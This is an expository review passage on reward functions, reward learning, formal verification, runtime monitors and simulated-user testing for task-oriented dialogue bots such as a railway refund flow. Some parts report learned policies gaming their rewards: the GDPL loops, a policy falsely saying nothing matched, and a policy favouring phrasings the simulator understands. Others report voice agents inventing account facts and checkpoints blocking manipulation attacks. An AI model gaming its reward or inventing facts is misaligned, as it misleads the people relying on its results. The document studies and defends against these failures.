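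Developers often want to add intermediate rewards, because a single reward at the end of a conversation makes learning slow. *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, 2018) describes potential-based shaping, which adds such rewards without changing the optimal policy. The developer assigns each state a value φ and adds γφ(*s′*) − φ(*s*) to the reward at every step. Over the whole conversation these additions cancel, except for −φ of the starting state, which no action can change. For the same reason, a developer cannot use them to make the bot ask for confirmation.

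### Learning the reward from users' ratings

If people are bad at choosing the numbers in a reward function, software can estimate them from users' ratings, as El Asri's did at Orange. An earlier attempt to do this grew out of Danieli and Gerbino's comparison of two train-timetable systems. The system that confirmed each detail explicitly succeeded more often than the one that confirmed implicitly, but its conversations were about twice as long. Danieli and Gerbino could not tell whether the extra successes were worth the extra time.

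Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE* (1997), proposed getting the answer from users. People carry out set tasks with the system and then rate how satisfied they are. For each conversation, researchers measure whether the system and the user exchanged the right information, and count costs such as turns and repairs. Their measure of success corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (*P*(*A*) − *P*(*E*)) / (1 − *P*(*E*))

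*P*(*A*) is the proportion of details that match the set task, and *P*(*E*) is the proportion expected to match by chance. In invented data loosely based on the two timetable systems, κ is 0.777 for the explicit system and 0.555 for the implicit one. A linear regression then finds the weights on success and costs that best predict users' ratings. A developer can use the resulting formula as a reward.

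*Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied the method to TOOT, another train-timetable system. The strongest predictor of satisfaction was how well the system recognised speech, followed by task success, with a weight of 0.33, and elapsed time, with a weight of −0.14. Because the method puts both measures on a common scale, these weights provide the trade-off between success and time that Danieli and Gerbino lacked. An improvement in success raises predicted satisfaction about 2.4 times as much as an equal improvement in time.

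The weights describe what correlated with satisfaction in past calls, which is not always what a policy should pursue. Accurate speech recognition, for example, depends partly on the line and the caller's voice. A policy rewarded for it can score higher by asking narrow questions whose answers are easy to recognise, even when callers would rather explain in their own words.

The formula may also not work for another system. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports tests that fitted the regression to one system and applied it to another. Predictions were much better for TOOT than for a system called ANNIE, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users. A railway might therefore need new ratings for each product, and would still get one set of weights for both commuters and tourists.

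Su raises the more practical objection that a deployed system can rarely determine whether it completed the task, because only the caller knows what they wanted. Su reports that even in experiments, where researchers assign the goal, recruited users failed to follow it exactly at least 20% of the time. For instance, a user whose task includes getting a restaurant's address may forget to ask for it and then report a success, while a check against the assigned task would count a failure.

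In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016) tried to learn from users without asking them every time. After each call about Cambridge restaurants, a neural network condenses the conversation into 64 numbers. A statistical model compares these with earlier conversations and estimates the probability that the caller would report a success. After an initial stage, the system asks the caller only if the estimate lies between 0.15 and 0.85, and otherwise relies on its own prediction. The model also allows for some callers giving wrong answers.

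Over 850 training conversations, the system asked users only about 150 times whether the call had succeeded. The resulting policy did slightly better than one trained by asking after every call. Users reported success in 90.9% of its later training calls, compared with 87.1% for the other policy. The users were paid volunteers, so customers with real journeys to book might answer more carefully or refuse to answer.

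The model was much worse at recognising failures than successes. Across three training runs, its predictions determined the reward for 2,096 conversations, of which users rated 204 as failures. It identified only 52% of these, so the policy received the full 20 points for nearly 100 conversations that users had rated as failures. The model had few failures to learn from because most conversations succeeded, and this imbalance grows as the policy improves.

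Su and colleagues' system learned to judge only whether a conversation had succeeded. They set the 20 points and the 1-point turn penalty by hand, so the confirmation threshold of 0.947 would apply to their system too. They acknowledge that a reward based mainly on success may be too simple for many commercial applications.

### Learning the reward from human operators

Inverse reinforcement learning does not use ratings. It assumes that people in recorded conversations were acting well and infers a reward that would explain their behaviour. A policy then learns to maximise that reward. Su reports that Paek and Pieraccini brought the idea to spoken dialogue in 2008.

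Guided Dialog Policy Learning (GDPL), the method that Takanobu and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains the reward and the policy together. One neural network is the policy and another, the reward estimator *f*(*s*, *a*), scores each action in its context. Training repeats these steps:

1. The software draws a sample of conversations between people from the MultiWOZ collection.
2. The current policy holds conversations with a user simulator.
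3. The estimator changes to give higher scores to the state–action pairs in the human conversations and lower scores to those in the policy's conversations.
4. Each action by the policy earns *f*(*s*, *a*) − log π(*a* | *s*). The second term favours less probable actions, which keeps the policy from settling on a few too early.
5. The policy changes to earn more of this reward.

Suppose human operators always ask for the day before they search for a train, but the policy searches without asking. Searching without a day appears only in the policy's conversations, so the estimator scores it lower. Once the policy behaves like the operators, the estimator can no longer separate the two sets of conversations.

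The bot gets a score at every turn rather than a single reward after a long wait. Takanobu and colleagues also wanted to avoid the turn penalty, which can push a bot to finish before it has done the job. They blame this penalty for one comparison system packing many actions into each turn and averaging about 3 turns per conversation, compared with about 7 for people. But two other systems trained with the same hand-set reward averaged around 10 turns, so the turn penalty alone cannot explain the short conversations.

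GDPL's learned reward tracked success: total reward averaged about 11 in successful conversations and about −72 in the rest. With one simulator, GDPL completed far more tasks than the comparison systems, but it had almost no advantage with another.

In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023) examined what the method rewards. They removed the part of training that lowers the scores of the policy's own actions. The reward estimator then gave high scores to anything human operators had done, so the policy could increase its total reward by repeating those actions. In one example, the bot keeps asking whether the user would like to try the same restaurant while the user keeps asking for details about it. The full method suppresses these loops because a repeated action soon becomes more common in the policy's conversations than in the human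 ones, which lowers its score.

But the full method developed a different fault, and its success rate began to fall after about ten rounds of training. The policy increasingly told users that nothing matched their request, and the simulator then ended the conversation. Operators sometimes have to say this, so the action appears in the human data. When Shimoyama and colleagues removed the conversations that contained it, the success rate did not fall.

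Their solution was to train the estimator separately and subtract 30,000 points whenever the policy repeated an action in the same state. This prevented both faults and gave better results than GDPL in their simulations. It also put a hand-written rule back into a method designed to avoid them, adding "don't repeat yourself" to the reward in the same way as "don't book without confirming". The resulting reward is not strictly Markov, because the software has to look back through the conversation to detect a repetition.

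Human conversations are also an uncertain guide to what a bot should do. A bot with a poor speech recogniser needs to confirm a station, but an operator who hears well has little reason to. Researchers have tried giving operators the same garbled input that the bot receives, but Su sees no reason to assume that people act optimally with such input. If operators sometimes skip a step the company requires, the estimator will reward skipping it. The developer cannot correct this by editing a line, because the reward is now a neural network.

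### The objective behind a hand-written rule

Hand-written policies involve the same trade-offs, but designers seldom write them down. The flow described earlier skips confirmation when the recogniser's confidence exceeds 0.9. If that score were an accurate probability and the only alternative were an explicit question, the confirmation formula would give *R* + *F* = 11. The designer has in effect valued the difference between a right and a wrong booking at 11 turns of a caller's time. A threshold of 0.95 would give 21. A designer who chose 0.9 because it seemed strict enough has probably never considered either figure.

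With a reward function, the company can discuss the figures directly. Suppose a railway earns £4 from a correct ticket, loses £8 on a wrong one and counts each extra turn as a loss of £0.20. Measured in turns, *R* is 20 and *F* is 40, so the bot should confirm unless *p* exceeds 0.983. If someone in the finance department disputes the £8, the developer can calculate the effect of a different figure. The developer could also put 0.983 into a hand-written flow, so an explicit objective is useful even to a company that never trains a policy.

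The choice of reward function also affects whether comparisons between policies are fair. Paek notes that researchers often score learned and hand-written policies on the reward that only the learned one was trained to maximise. If a hand-written policy uses a confidence threshold, they should first tune that threshold for the same reward. Otherwise, the learned policy may win only because the hand-written one was designed for a different goal.

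This is a good argument for stating objectives, but a stated objective can still be the wrong one. In a trial of NJFun, an early learned telephone system, the policy improved on the measure it was trained for, but user ratings stayed the same. Software can check some outcomes more reliably by comparing the company's database with the result the customer should have got, but only if it has a record of that result. Other harms are hard to score, such as the embarrassment of a customer whose bot reads a medical appointment aloud on a train. A designer can forbid the bot from doing that without deciding how many extra turns of conversation would be equally bad.

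## Which behaviours can be guaranteed before release

Suppose a railway requires its bot to check a customer's identity before it issues a refund. A designer can write this rule into a flow and still leave a path that skips the check. If the policy is a graph of steps, a short search can find any such path or prove that the bot follows the rule in every possible conversation.

### Searching a refund flow

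| Step | What the bot does | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what the customer wants | Refund: 2. Anything else: 8 |
| 2 | Asks for the booking reference | Found: 3. Not found: 2 again, or 8 after three attempts |
| 3 | Compares the customer's name and postcode with the booking | Match: 4. No match: 8 |
| 4 | Looks up whether the ticket is refundable | Yes: 5. No: 7 |
| 5 | States the amount and asks the customer to confirm | "Yes": 6. "No": 7 |
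| 6 | Issues the refund | 7 |
| 7 | Ends the conversation | None |
| 8 | Transfers the customer to a member of staff | None |

To check the rule, the developer deletes the arrow that leads from step 3 to step 4 after a match, then lists every step the bot can still reach. From step 1 it can go to 2 or 8, from 2 to 3 or 8, and from 3 only to 8. Step 6, the refund, is not on the list, so every route to a refund uses the deleted arrow, which the bot takes only after a match. The search follows every remaining arrow regardless of what the customer says, so the proof holds for conversations of any length.

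Now suppose a developer adds a shortcut. Passengers on cancelled trains can get a refund on any ticket, so the bot goes straight from step 2 to step 5 to avoid the lookup in step 4. The shortcut also skips step 3. A new search reaches step 6 by the route 1, 2, 5, 6. A tester would find this mistake only by asking for a refund on a cancelled train.

In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) automate this kind of search for agents built with four common toolkits. Their program extracts the graph from the developer's code, removes every step where a person gives approval and checks whether the agent can still reach a sensitive function. It also finds dead ends, which VUI completeness rules out. They tested it on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps, which they wrote themselves and seeded with faults. In one workflow, the search found that a review of a drafted email was missing, a fault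 that ten random runs had not exposed. The basic checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps.

For more complicated rules, developers can use a model checker, a program that tests a model of a system against a formal rule. They usually write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for stating when things may happen. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example G(¬*auth* ⇒ ¬*access*), which means that an unauthenticated user never has access to the data. *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows* (Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo, 2023) applies model checking to chatbots at the design stage. According to *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024), Silva and colleagues tried their method on a hotel-booking bot, and it was acceptably easy for developers to learn.

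A proof of this kind applies to the model, which may differ from the bot. Extracting the graph automatically reduces this risk but does not remove it. For one toolkit, Agentproof recognises a human approval step by checking for "human" in the step's name, so a step called "human_summary" that involves no person could count as an approval.

### What the proof leaves open

Speech recognition and language understanding determine which arrow in the graph the bot takes. If the customer says "yes?" at step 5 because they didn't catch the amount, the bot may follow the graph and still issue a refund that nobody agreed to.

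The rule may also be wrong. A matching name and postcode is poor evidence of identity if the customer's former partner knows both. Developers can also agree on a rule but disagree about what satisfies it. *Veritas* (2026) compares two automatically written checkers for a banking task in which the agent must verify a customer before submitting a card application. One looks for a new entry in the bank's verification history, while the other looks for an exchange in which the agent asks for identity details and the customer gives them. In one test case the exchange occurs but the entry is missing, and the official verdict is a fail.

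The search assumes that the company's software works. If the identity service returns "match" whenever its database is offline, the bot will refund strangers while still following the approved route. If a refund request times out after the money has been sent and the software automatically retries it, the customer gets two refunds.

Customers also move between flows. *CoDial* (2025), a framework for writing dialogue flows, includes global actions that can start at any point. Suppose "change booking" is one of them. A customer passes the identity check for their own booking, switches to "change booking" at step 5, enters someone else's reference and returns to the refund. Each flow passes the search on its own, and so does the combined graph, because the bot did check an identity earlier in the conversation. The rule needs to require a check for the booking that the bot is about to refund,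 and the model needs to record which booking each check covered. Similarly, Ferrando (2026) notes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a checker cannot distinguish approval for one task from approval for another unless each task has an identifier.

The number of combinations grows quickly as flows are added. If a bot has ten flows of eight steps and can pause each flow at any step, there are 8¹⁰, or just over a billion, combinations of positions. Rules multiply in a similar way when they are combined. A typical "after this, that must follow" rule needs three states in Agentproof, so joining ten of them into one rule can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. The developer can avoid this by checking the ten rules separately, since a flow that passes all ten checks also satisfies the combined rule. For the flows, the developer can simply forbid interruptions between the identity check and the refund.

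### Tables, trees and networks

Whether a developer can check a policy depends on its form, and a learned policy can have a simple one. Reinforcement learning can produce a table with one action for each state, as it did for NJFun. Suppose such a table has 40 rows, 25 of which describe customers whose identity the bot has not verified. A developer can read those 25 rows to see whether any contain "issue refund". This is easier than checking a hand-written policy spread over thousands of lines of code.

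*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies formal checking to the choices of language models. The program describes a state to the language model, asks for an action and explores only the states that action can lead to. A model checker then calculates the exact probability that the resulting policy breaks a safety rule. In one task, the language model must cross a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling through a hole. The method requires a finite task, a language model with no memory of earlier steps, and fixed random seeds so that the same prompt always produces the same action. It would not work on a customer conversation in free text, because nobody can list everything a customer might type.

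A neural policy that takes the tracker's probabilities as input has a similar problem. These probabilities vary continuously, so a proof has to cover whole ranges of inputs at once. Tools can do this for some networks, but their results are uneven. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that, on one image-recognition benchmark, tools settled some properties in under ten seconds and left others undecided.

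Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a decision tree to imitate the network, because a tree is easier to check. The training gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm. They test the method on a toy version of the video game Pong, in which five continuous numbers describe the ball and paddle. Both the game and the tree consist of linear pieces, so a solver can search for a starting position from which the ball fails to return safely to the upper half of the screen within 40 steps. The solver found one, so they lengthened the paddle slightly and proved that the tree never loses with the longer paddle.

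The tree played as well as the network and had fewer than 1,000 nodes. But the proof relied on knowing exactly how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues could not prove the same thing for the original Atari game because they did not have its equations of motion. Nobody has equations for how customers behave either, so it is very hard to prove that most customers will get their refund. But a developer can still prove the identity rule, just by checking that no branch for an unverified customer ends in a refund.

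A tree that can be verified may still be hard to understand. The 2024 paper *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* points out that people cannot work through the calculations in a very deep tree themselves. A developer might therefore prove that the bot never makes a forbidden refund but still struggle to explain why it asked for the postcode twice.

Another approach blocks forbidden actions without verifying the learned policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds the program that blocks them, called a shield, from rules written in temporal logic. The shield works the same way however complicated the policy is, but it needs a model of which actions are unsafe in which states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier shields typically assume known transition probabilities, which developers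 seldom have. Its guarantees hold across a range of probabilities, which software can estimate from samples. The identity rule needs only an action mask that removes "issue refund" until the identity check succeeds.

### Checking each action as it happens

A runtime monitor checks the bot's behaviour against a formal rule during the conversation. Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi (2023) built one for Rasa bots, and RV4Chatbot extended the approach to Dialogflow. The test bot helps a user arrange objects on a simulated factory floor. One rule forbids putting an object in an occupied position, and another forbids placing an object "left of" something that isn't there. The last rule requires the language-understanding confidence score to be above 60% for every message.

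Gatti and colleagues report that the monitor correctly verified all three rules and added no noticeable delay. Their timing test used a bot with three intents and a conversation of 12 messages, far smaller than a commercial system. The Dialogflow version consults the monitor before acting, but the Rasa version detects a wrong action only after the bot has carried it out. Late detection is adequate for a misplaced robot in a simulation, but not for a refund, because the money has already been sent.

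Ferrando's 2026 paper proves that a monitor prevents every forbidden effect under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through the checkpoint.
- The system checks and completes one action at a time.
- The monitor rejects every forbidden action.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor, actually stops the action.

The second condition is easy to overlook. A railway that limits each customer to £100 in refunds can still pay one customer £120 if its software checks two £60 requests before recording either.

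In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a checkpoint between language-model agents and simulated software for a shop, an airline and a phone company. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, to write 45 rules covering 43 functions and to prove that the checkpoint allows a function call only if it satisfies the rules as formally defined. The checkpoint refuses a call if data is missing. It also records a single-use operation as soon as it sends the request, which prevents a double refund after a timeout.

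Five fairly small language models each attempted 278 tasks. They made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, without the checkpoint and none with it. They completed 72.7% of tasks without the checkpoint. With it, they completed 68.9% when told only that a call had failed, and 70.9% when also given the broken rule and a hint. The difference between 70.9% and 72.7% could easily be due to chance.

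The proof does not establish that the rules themselves are correct. A language model drafted them and people corrected them, but the reviewers may have missed errors. The proof also excludes the step that turns a customer's free-form "yes" into a record of consent. In the experiments, another language model performed this step and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) adds a function that only records the user's approval, so that later rules can require it. If the agent misunderstands the customer and calls this function, the rule is still satisfied.

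### What the bot does and what it tells the customer

These checkpoints control what a bot does to an account, but a bot can also harm a customer by telling them something false. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested 14 voice systems on simulated calls to an energy company, whose software withheld account data until the caller passed an identity check. The agents respected this restriction on 99.0% of calls but made the right account changes on only 54.8%. An agent can respect the restriction by never verifying the caller and doing nothing. Meyer and colleagues also point out that although the software keeps account facts from the agent, it "cannot prevent the model from inventing them".

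The simulated callers often could not tell that a call had failed. They considered their goals met on 2,072 calls, of which 1,122 had failed. For example, an agent might tell a caller that it had recorded a payment, and the caller could not check the amount.

Sankar and colleagues found the same limit when they tested their checkpoint against attempts to manipulate the agent. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did harm only through the agent's reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the checkpoint and 41.0% without it.

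A bot that uses only fixed sentences gives the developer more control over its words. The developer can place "Your refund is on its way" after step 6, allow it only when the payment software reports success, and use the same graph search to prove that no customer receives the sentence earlier. But a fixed sentence can still contain wrong data. In Meyer and colleagues' tests, one account function returned zero arrears for customers who had missed an instalment of a payment plan, because it covered only ordinary bills. The agents repeated the zero, and a fixed sentence with a blank for the amount would have shown the same wrong figure.

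Some legal rules restrict what can be said, such as the Thai ban on revealing a debt to the wrong person. Withholding account data until after an identity check is not enough to guarantee compliance, because the language model could still reveal the debt if its instructions mention debt collection. A builder who wants a guarantee can use fixed sentences until the person has confirmed who they are, and only then bring in the language model.

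### What 3,000 clean tests can establish

When a language model composes the replies, the builder has to rely mainly on testing. If the bot breaks a rule in a proportion *p* of conversations, the probability that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the violation rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

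*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For a chatbot, 3,000 tests without a violation give an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, or about 1,000 violations in a million conversations. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 1,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a violation. A new model or a change to the instructions may alter the violation rate, so strictly the tests must be run again, whereas a developer can repeat the graph search in under a second.

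O'Reilly's *Case Summary* explains that the formula requires independent tests with a constant probability of failure. Suppose the railway runs 60 scripts 50 times each on a hand-written bot that always responds in the same way. That makes 3,000 tests but only 60 different conversations, so the bound is closer to 3/60, or 5%, and even that assumes the scripts are a random sample of what customers do. With a language-model agent, repeats show how consistent it is, which pass^k measures, but not how it handles situations missing from the scripts.

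Real customers may also do things that testers never try. Suppose 2% of customers change the booking after the identity check, and the bot then refunds the wrong person in one in ten of these cases. That makes 2,000 wrong refunds per million conversations, twice the bound. If no tester changes a booking at that point, the railway could run any number of tests without finding the fault.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a harmful response and look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. From this they can forecast rare failures across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. These forecasts still need test queries that resemble the ones customers will send.

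Developers can also build a model of the users and verify the bot against that model. *Do You Understand How I Feel?* (2026) does this for therapy chatbots. It uses recorded conversations to estimate how often each kind of remark occurs in each phase of a session, then compares strategies for the bot in the resulting probabilistic model. The conclusions apply to real patients only if those patients respond as the recorded ones did.

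Even background noise can make a test unrepresentative. The voice systems that Meyer and colleagues tested completed 38.7% of calls when the caller was in a quiet room and 8.6% when a television was on.

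## Experiments with simulated users

Researchers compare policies mostly on user simulators because few railways could recruit enough people for 3,000 test conversations, let alone the tens of thousands that training may take. The main comparisons of hand-written and learned policies date from 2017 to 2021, before language-model agents, but they are still useful because the researchers could change the policy while keeping the rest of the system the same.

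### How a simulated customer works

Most of these experiments used an agenda-based simulator, a design from 2007. The simulator starts with a goal made up of constraints (a train from Cambridge to Norwich on Wednesday) and requests (the price). Its agenda is a stack of things still to say. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) describes the stack as starting with one item for each constraint and request, and a goodbye at the bottom. The simulator takes what it says next from the top of the stack.

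| Speaker | Words | Agenda afterwards, top item first |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | Give departure, give destination, give day, ask price, say goodbye |
| Simulator | "A train from Cambridge to Norwich, please." | Give day, ask price, say goodbye |
| Bot | "What day do you want to travel to Harwich?" | Correct destination, give day, ask price, say goodbye |
| Simulator | "No, to Norwich, on Wednesday." | Ask price, say goodbye |
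| Bot | "There is a train at 9.15." | Ask price, say goodbye |
| Simulator | "How much is it?" | Say goodbye |
| Bot | "£18." | Say goodbye |
| Simulator | "Thanks, goodbye." | Empty |

When the bot makes its mistake about Harwich, the simulator pushes a correction onto the top of its agenda. After each push, a clean-up step deletes duplicates and questions the bot has already answered. If the bot had mentioned the price along with the train, the simulator would not have asked for it. *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020) notes that the conversation ends when the agenda is empty.

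The simulator in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) draws each user goal at random from a file of goals extracted from labelled real conversations. Because the simulator has the goal, it can check whether the bot met it.

### PyDial, 2017

Casanueva and colleagues ran their benchmark on PyDial, an open-source toolkit for spoken dialogue systems. Its simulator has 26 parameters, such as how often the customer repeats or confirms something, and draws new values for every conversation. It sends the bot abstract acts, such as "inform: area = north", instead of sentences. An error model corrupts some of these acts and attaches confidence scores, to imitate a speech recogniser.

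The benchmark has 18 tasks, which combine three domains with six sets of conditions. A customer can specify 3 details of a restaurant in Cambridge, 6 of a restaurant in San Francisco and 11 of a laptop. The conditions vary the error rate (0%, 15% or 30%), how much information customers volunteer, and whether the learned policies have action masks, which are hand-written rules that remove unsuitable actions. Casanueva and colleagues trained each learned policy on 4,000 simulated conversations, repeated the training with ten random seeds and tested each trained policy on 500 conversations.

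| Policy | Success, Cambridge | Success, San Francisco | Success, laptops | Success, all 18 tasks | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 96.5% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% | 9.8 |
| GP-SARSA | 94.4% | 81.7% | 66.1% | 80.7% | 7.3 |
| eNAC | 87.6% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 77.2% | 6.7 |
| DQN | 91.3% | 66.3% | 61.0% | 72.9% | 6.8 |
| A2C | 72.8% | 38.2% | 34.9% | 48.6% | 0.4 |

GP-SARSA and DQN estimate the total score that each action will lead to and choose the action with the highest estimate, while eNAC and A2C adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. All four did worse as the domain grew. The bot has separate actions for requesting and confirming each detail, so a learner has far more combinations to try in a laptop shop than in a restaurant guide. In this benchmark, larger domains hurt the learned policies much more than the hand-written rules, although people often argue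 that hand-written rules cannot cope with large domains.

More training did not reliably help. After 10,000 conversations, DQN had risen to 78.5%, but GP-SARSA had hardly changed and eNAC had fallen from 77.2% to 66.0%. Casanueva and colleagues suggest that eNAC fell because they had chosen its settings for training on 4,000 conversations.

No learned policy had a higher success rate than the hand-written one on any task, although GP-SARSA equalled it once. Learned policies earned a higher reward on three tasks, all about Cambridge restaurants and all with recognition errors. On one of these, with 15% errors, DQN succeeded less often than the hand-written policy (93.4% against 96.7%) but scored higher (11.9 against 11.0). Under the usual reward of 20 points for success minus one point per turn, these figures imply that DQN took about 6.8 turns per conversation and the hand-written policy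 about 8.3. With those success rates and conversation lengths, DQN scores higher only if the reward for success is less than about 47 points. The hand-written policy would have scored higher with the 80-point success reward that other researchers have used.

Recognition errors hurt every policy. In the laptop-shopping domain, with action masks and standard simulated users, the hand-written policy's success rate fell from 97.0% without errors to 76.1% at a 30% error rate. eNAC fell from 91.4% to 64.6%, and GP-SARSA from 89.1% to 44.9%. The larger drops for the learned policies were somewhat unexpected, because handling uncertainty about what the user said is one of the main arguments for learning a policy. A learned policy matched the hand-written one at the highest error rate only in the smallest domain, where GP-SARSA reached 89.6%.

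A learned policy's performance also depends on the error rate used in training. On San Francisco restaurants, GP-SARSA averaged 2.7 points when trained and tested with 30% errors, but −12.3 when trained without errors and tested with 30%. The opposite mismatch was much less harmful. On error-free Cambridge conversations, DQN scored 13.8 when trained with 30% errors and 12.7 when trained without any. It is therefore safer to train with a high error rate when the recogniser's accuracy is uncertain.

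### Feudal and FeudalGain

A year later the Cambridge group closed much of the gap. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management in Large Domains*, Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2018) split each decision in two. A master policy first decides whether to ask about a particular detail or do something else, such as offer a restaurant, and a second policy then picks the action. The policies for different details share parameters, so what the bot learns about confirming the type of food also applies to confirming the area.

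The new policy, Feudal, earned more reward than the hand-written one on 12 of the 18 tasks. It had a higher success rate on only five, mostly those with 30% recognition errors, so many of its wins again came from shorter conversations. With no recognition errors and action masks on, which should have been the easiest conditions, it completed only 65.5% of laptop conversations, compared with 97.0% for the hand-written policy. Casanueva and colleagues read the conversations and found that Feudal had overestimated the value of a wrong action and repeated it until the simulated customer gave up. Removing the masks largely fixed the fault and raised success to 94.1%, which a builder would have had trouble predicting because the masks are a safeguard.

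Geishauser, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Does the User Want?*, identified a weakness in how Feudal learned to ask questions. If the bot asks about price, confirms that the customer wants somewhere cheap, and then says goodbye without giving the address, the conversation fails and the two sensible questions receive only turn penalties. Their version, FeudalGain, scores each question separately. It compares the tracker's probabilities for the detail it asked about before and after the answer, and gives the question +1 if they changed by more than a set threshold and −1 if not.

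After 4,000 conversations, FeudalGain's mean success rate was 97.7% for Cambridge restaurants, 93.8% for San Francisco restaurants and 91.7% for laptops. PyDial's hand-written policy had rates of 96.3%, 90.4% and 88.5%. FeudalGain was ahead on both success and reward in 16 of the 18 tasks. After 400 conversations, it had been behind in all three domains.

A learned policy can beat hand-written rules in this benchmark, but this took four years of work on the learning methods. The two improvements that mattered most gave the learner knowledge that designers already have, namely that confirming an area is much like confirming a price and that a good question gets the bot new information.

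Geishauser and colleagues also tested FeudalGain with people, against a version of Feudal with better exploration. They chose policies trained on just 200 simulated conversations, to show how quickly FeudalGain learned. In simulation, FeudalGain had scored 12.9 and the Feudal policy 11.7, which at about six turns a conversation would mean success rates of roughly 95% and 89%. With people, over 400 conversations each, they succeeded 71% and 43% of the time. The simulated results had the policies in the right order but greatly understated the difference. The trial did not include the hand-written policy, so it cannot show whether FeudalGain would also outperform the rules with people.

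### A simulator that speaks in sentences

PyDial's error model imitates misunderstandings statistically. In their 2020 comparison, Takanobu and colleagues instead used a simulator that writes sentences and interprets the bot's replies, so real language errors could build up over a conversation. GDPL, a learned policy, completed 54.1% of tasks in that setup, compared with 80.9% for the hand-written policy.

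The hand-written policy's lead over GDPL grew with the complexity of the task. Takanobu and colleagues drew 100 goals with one need, 100 with two and 100 with three. When the customer needed one thing, such as a train, the hand-written policy completed 87% of the goals and GDPL 60%. With two needs, the figures were 78% and 42%. With three, such as a train, a hotel and a restaurant, they were 69% and 21%.

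They then hired 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to try each of five systems.

| Policy | Other main components | Success, simulator | Success, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Separate language understanding, rule-based tracker | 80.9% | 62% |
| Learned, one network for the whole job | None | 48.5% | 23% |
| Learned, also writes the replies | Separate language understanding, rule-based tracker | 47.7% | 23% |
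| Learned, also writes the replies | Learned tracker | 40.4% | 14% |
| Hand-written | Learned tracker | 27.8% | 27% |

The best system in simulation was also the best with people, but its success rate fell by 19 percentage points. The success rates of all three systems with learned policies fell by more than half. The system that came last in simulation came second with people, although 100 conversations are too few to distinguish success rates of 27% and 23%. People used phrasings that were new to the systems and did things that the simulator did not, such as checking that the bot had booked for seven. Takanobu and colleagues conclude that simulation "remarkably overestimates" performance with people but is good enough for the early stages of development.

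The table is not a fair comparison of hand-written and learned policies, because the learned policies in it also wrote the bot's sentences, and bad wording may explain some of their failures. GDPL was the only learned policy tested in a system that was otherwise identical to the hand-written one, and it was not among the five.

### The same understanding for both policies

Lin, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Joint System-Wise Optimization for Pipeline Goal-Oriented Dialog System*, studied which component limited these systems' performance. They started with a policy trained as if every other component worked perfectly. In a complete system it finished 74.1% of tasks, compared with 81.6% for the hand-written policy. Further training inside the complete system, which exposed the policy to real misunderstandings, raised the completion rate to 77.7%. A new way of choosing how many things to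 say in one turn raised it to 80.3%.

Lin and colleagues then used the simulator to produce training data that improved the bot's language understanding. The simulator first selects a meaning, such as "inform: day = Wednesday", and then uses a template to turn it into a sentence. Each sentence therefore comes with the correct label and doesn't need labelling by hand. The researchers added these examples to the human conversations and retrained the bot's understanding model.

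| Policy | Language understanding | Success, simulator | Success, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Original | 81.6% | 62% |
| Learned | Original | 80.3% | |
| Hand-written | Improved | 91.4% | 78% |
| Learned | Improved | 90.2% | |
| Learned, with reward bonus | Improved | 93.8% | 78% |

A better understanding model added 9.8 points to the hand-written policy's success and 9.9 to the learned one's. Swapping one policy for the other changed success by little more than a point, whichever understanding model the system used. This is the best evidence in these studies that understanding limited success more than the policy did. If the system wrongly recognises a place name as "Harwich", even a perfect policy will look up the wrong trains. A plain set of rules does well once the input is right.

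The learned policy's lead of 2.4 points in simulation came from the reward bonus for choosing acts that the simulator's own understanding model interprets correctly. A simulated customer who misreads the bot's replies will fail the task, so the policy does better in simulation when it finds phrasings that the simulator understands. People do not share the simulator's particular weaknesses, and the lead disappeared when the policy was tested with them.

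In the human test, twenty people held 100 conversations with each system, a sample so small that a true difference of ten points could easily go unnoticed. The 62% for the original hand-written system comes from Takanobu and colleagues' test with different people. Lin and colleagues tested that system again and got a lower figure, so the improvement from better understanding was probably at least as large as the table suggests. A system built on a single language model, which had won a research competition the year before, succeeded 77% of the time with the same testers. By then, three different designs were performing about equally well with people.

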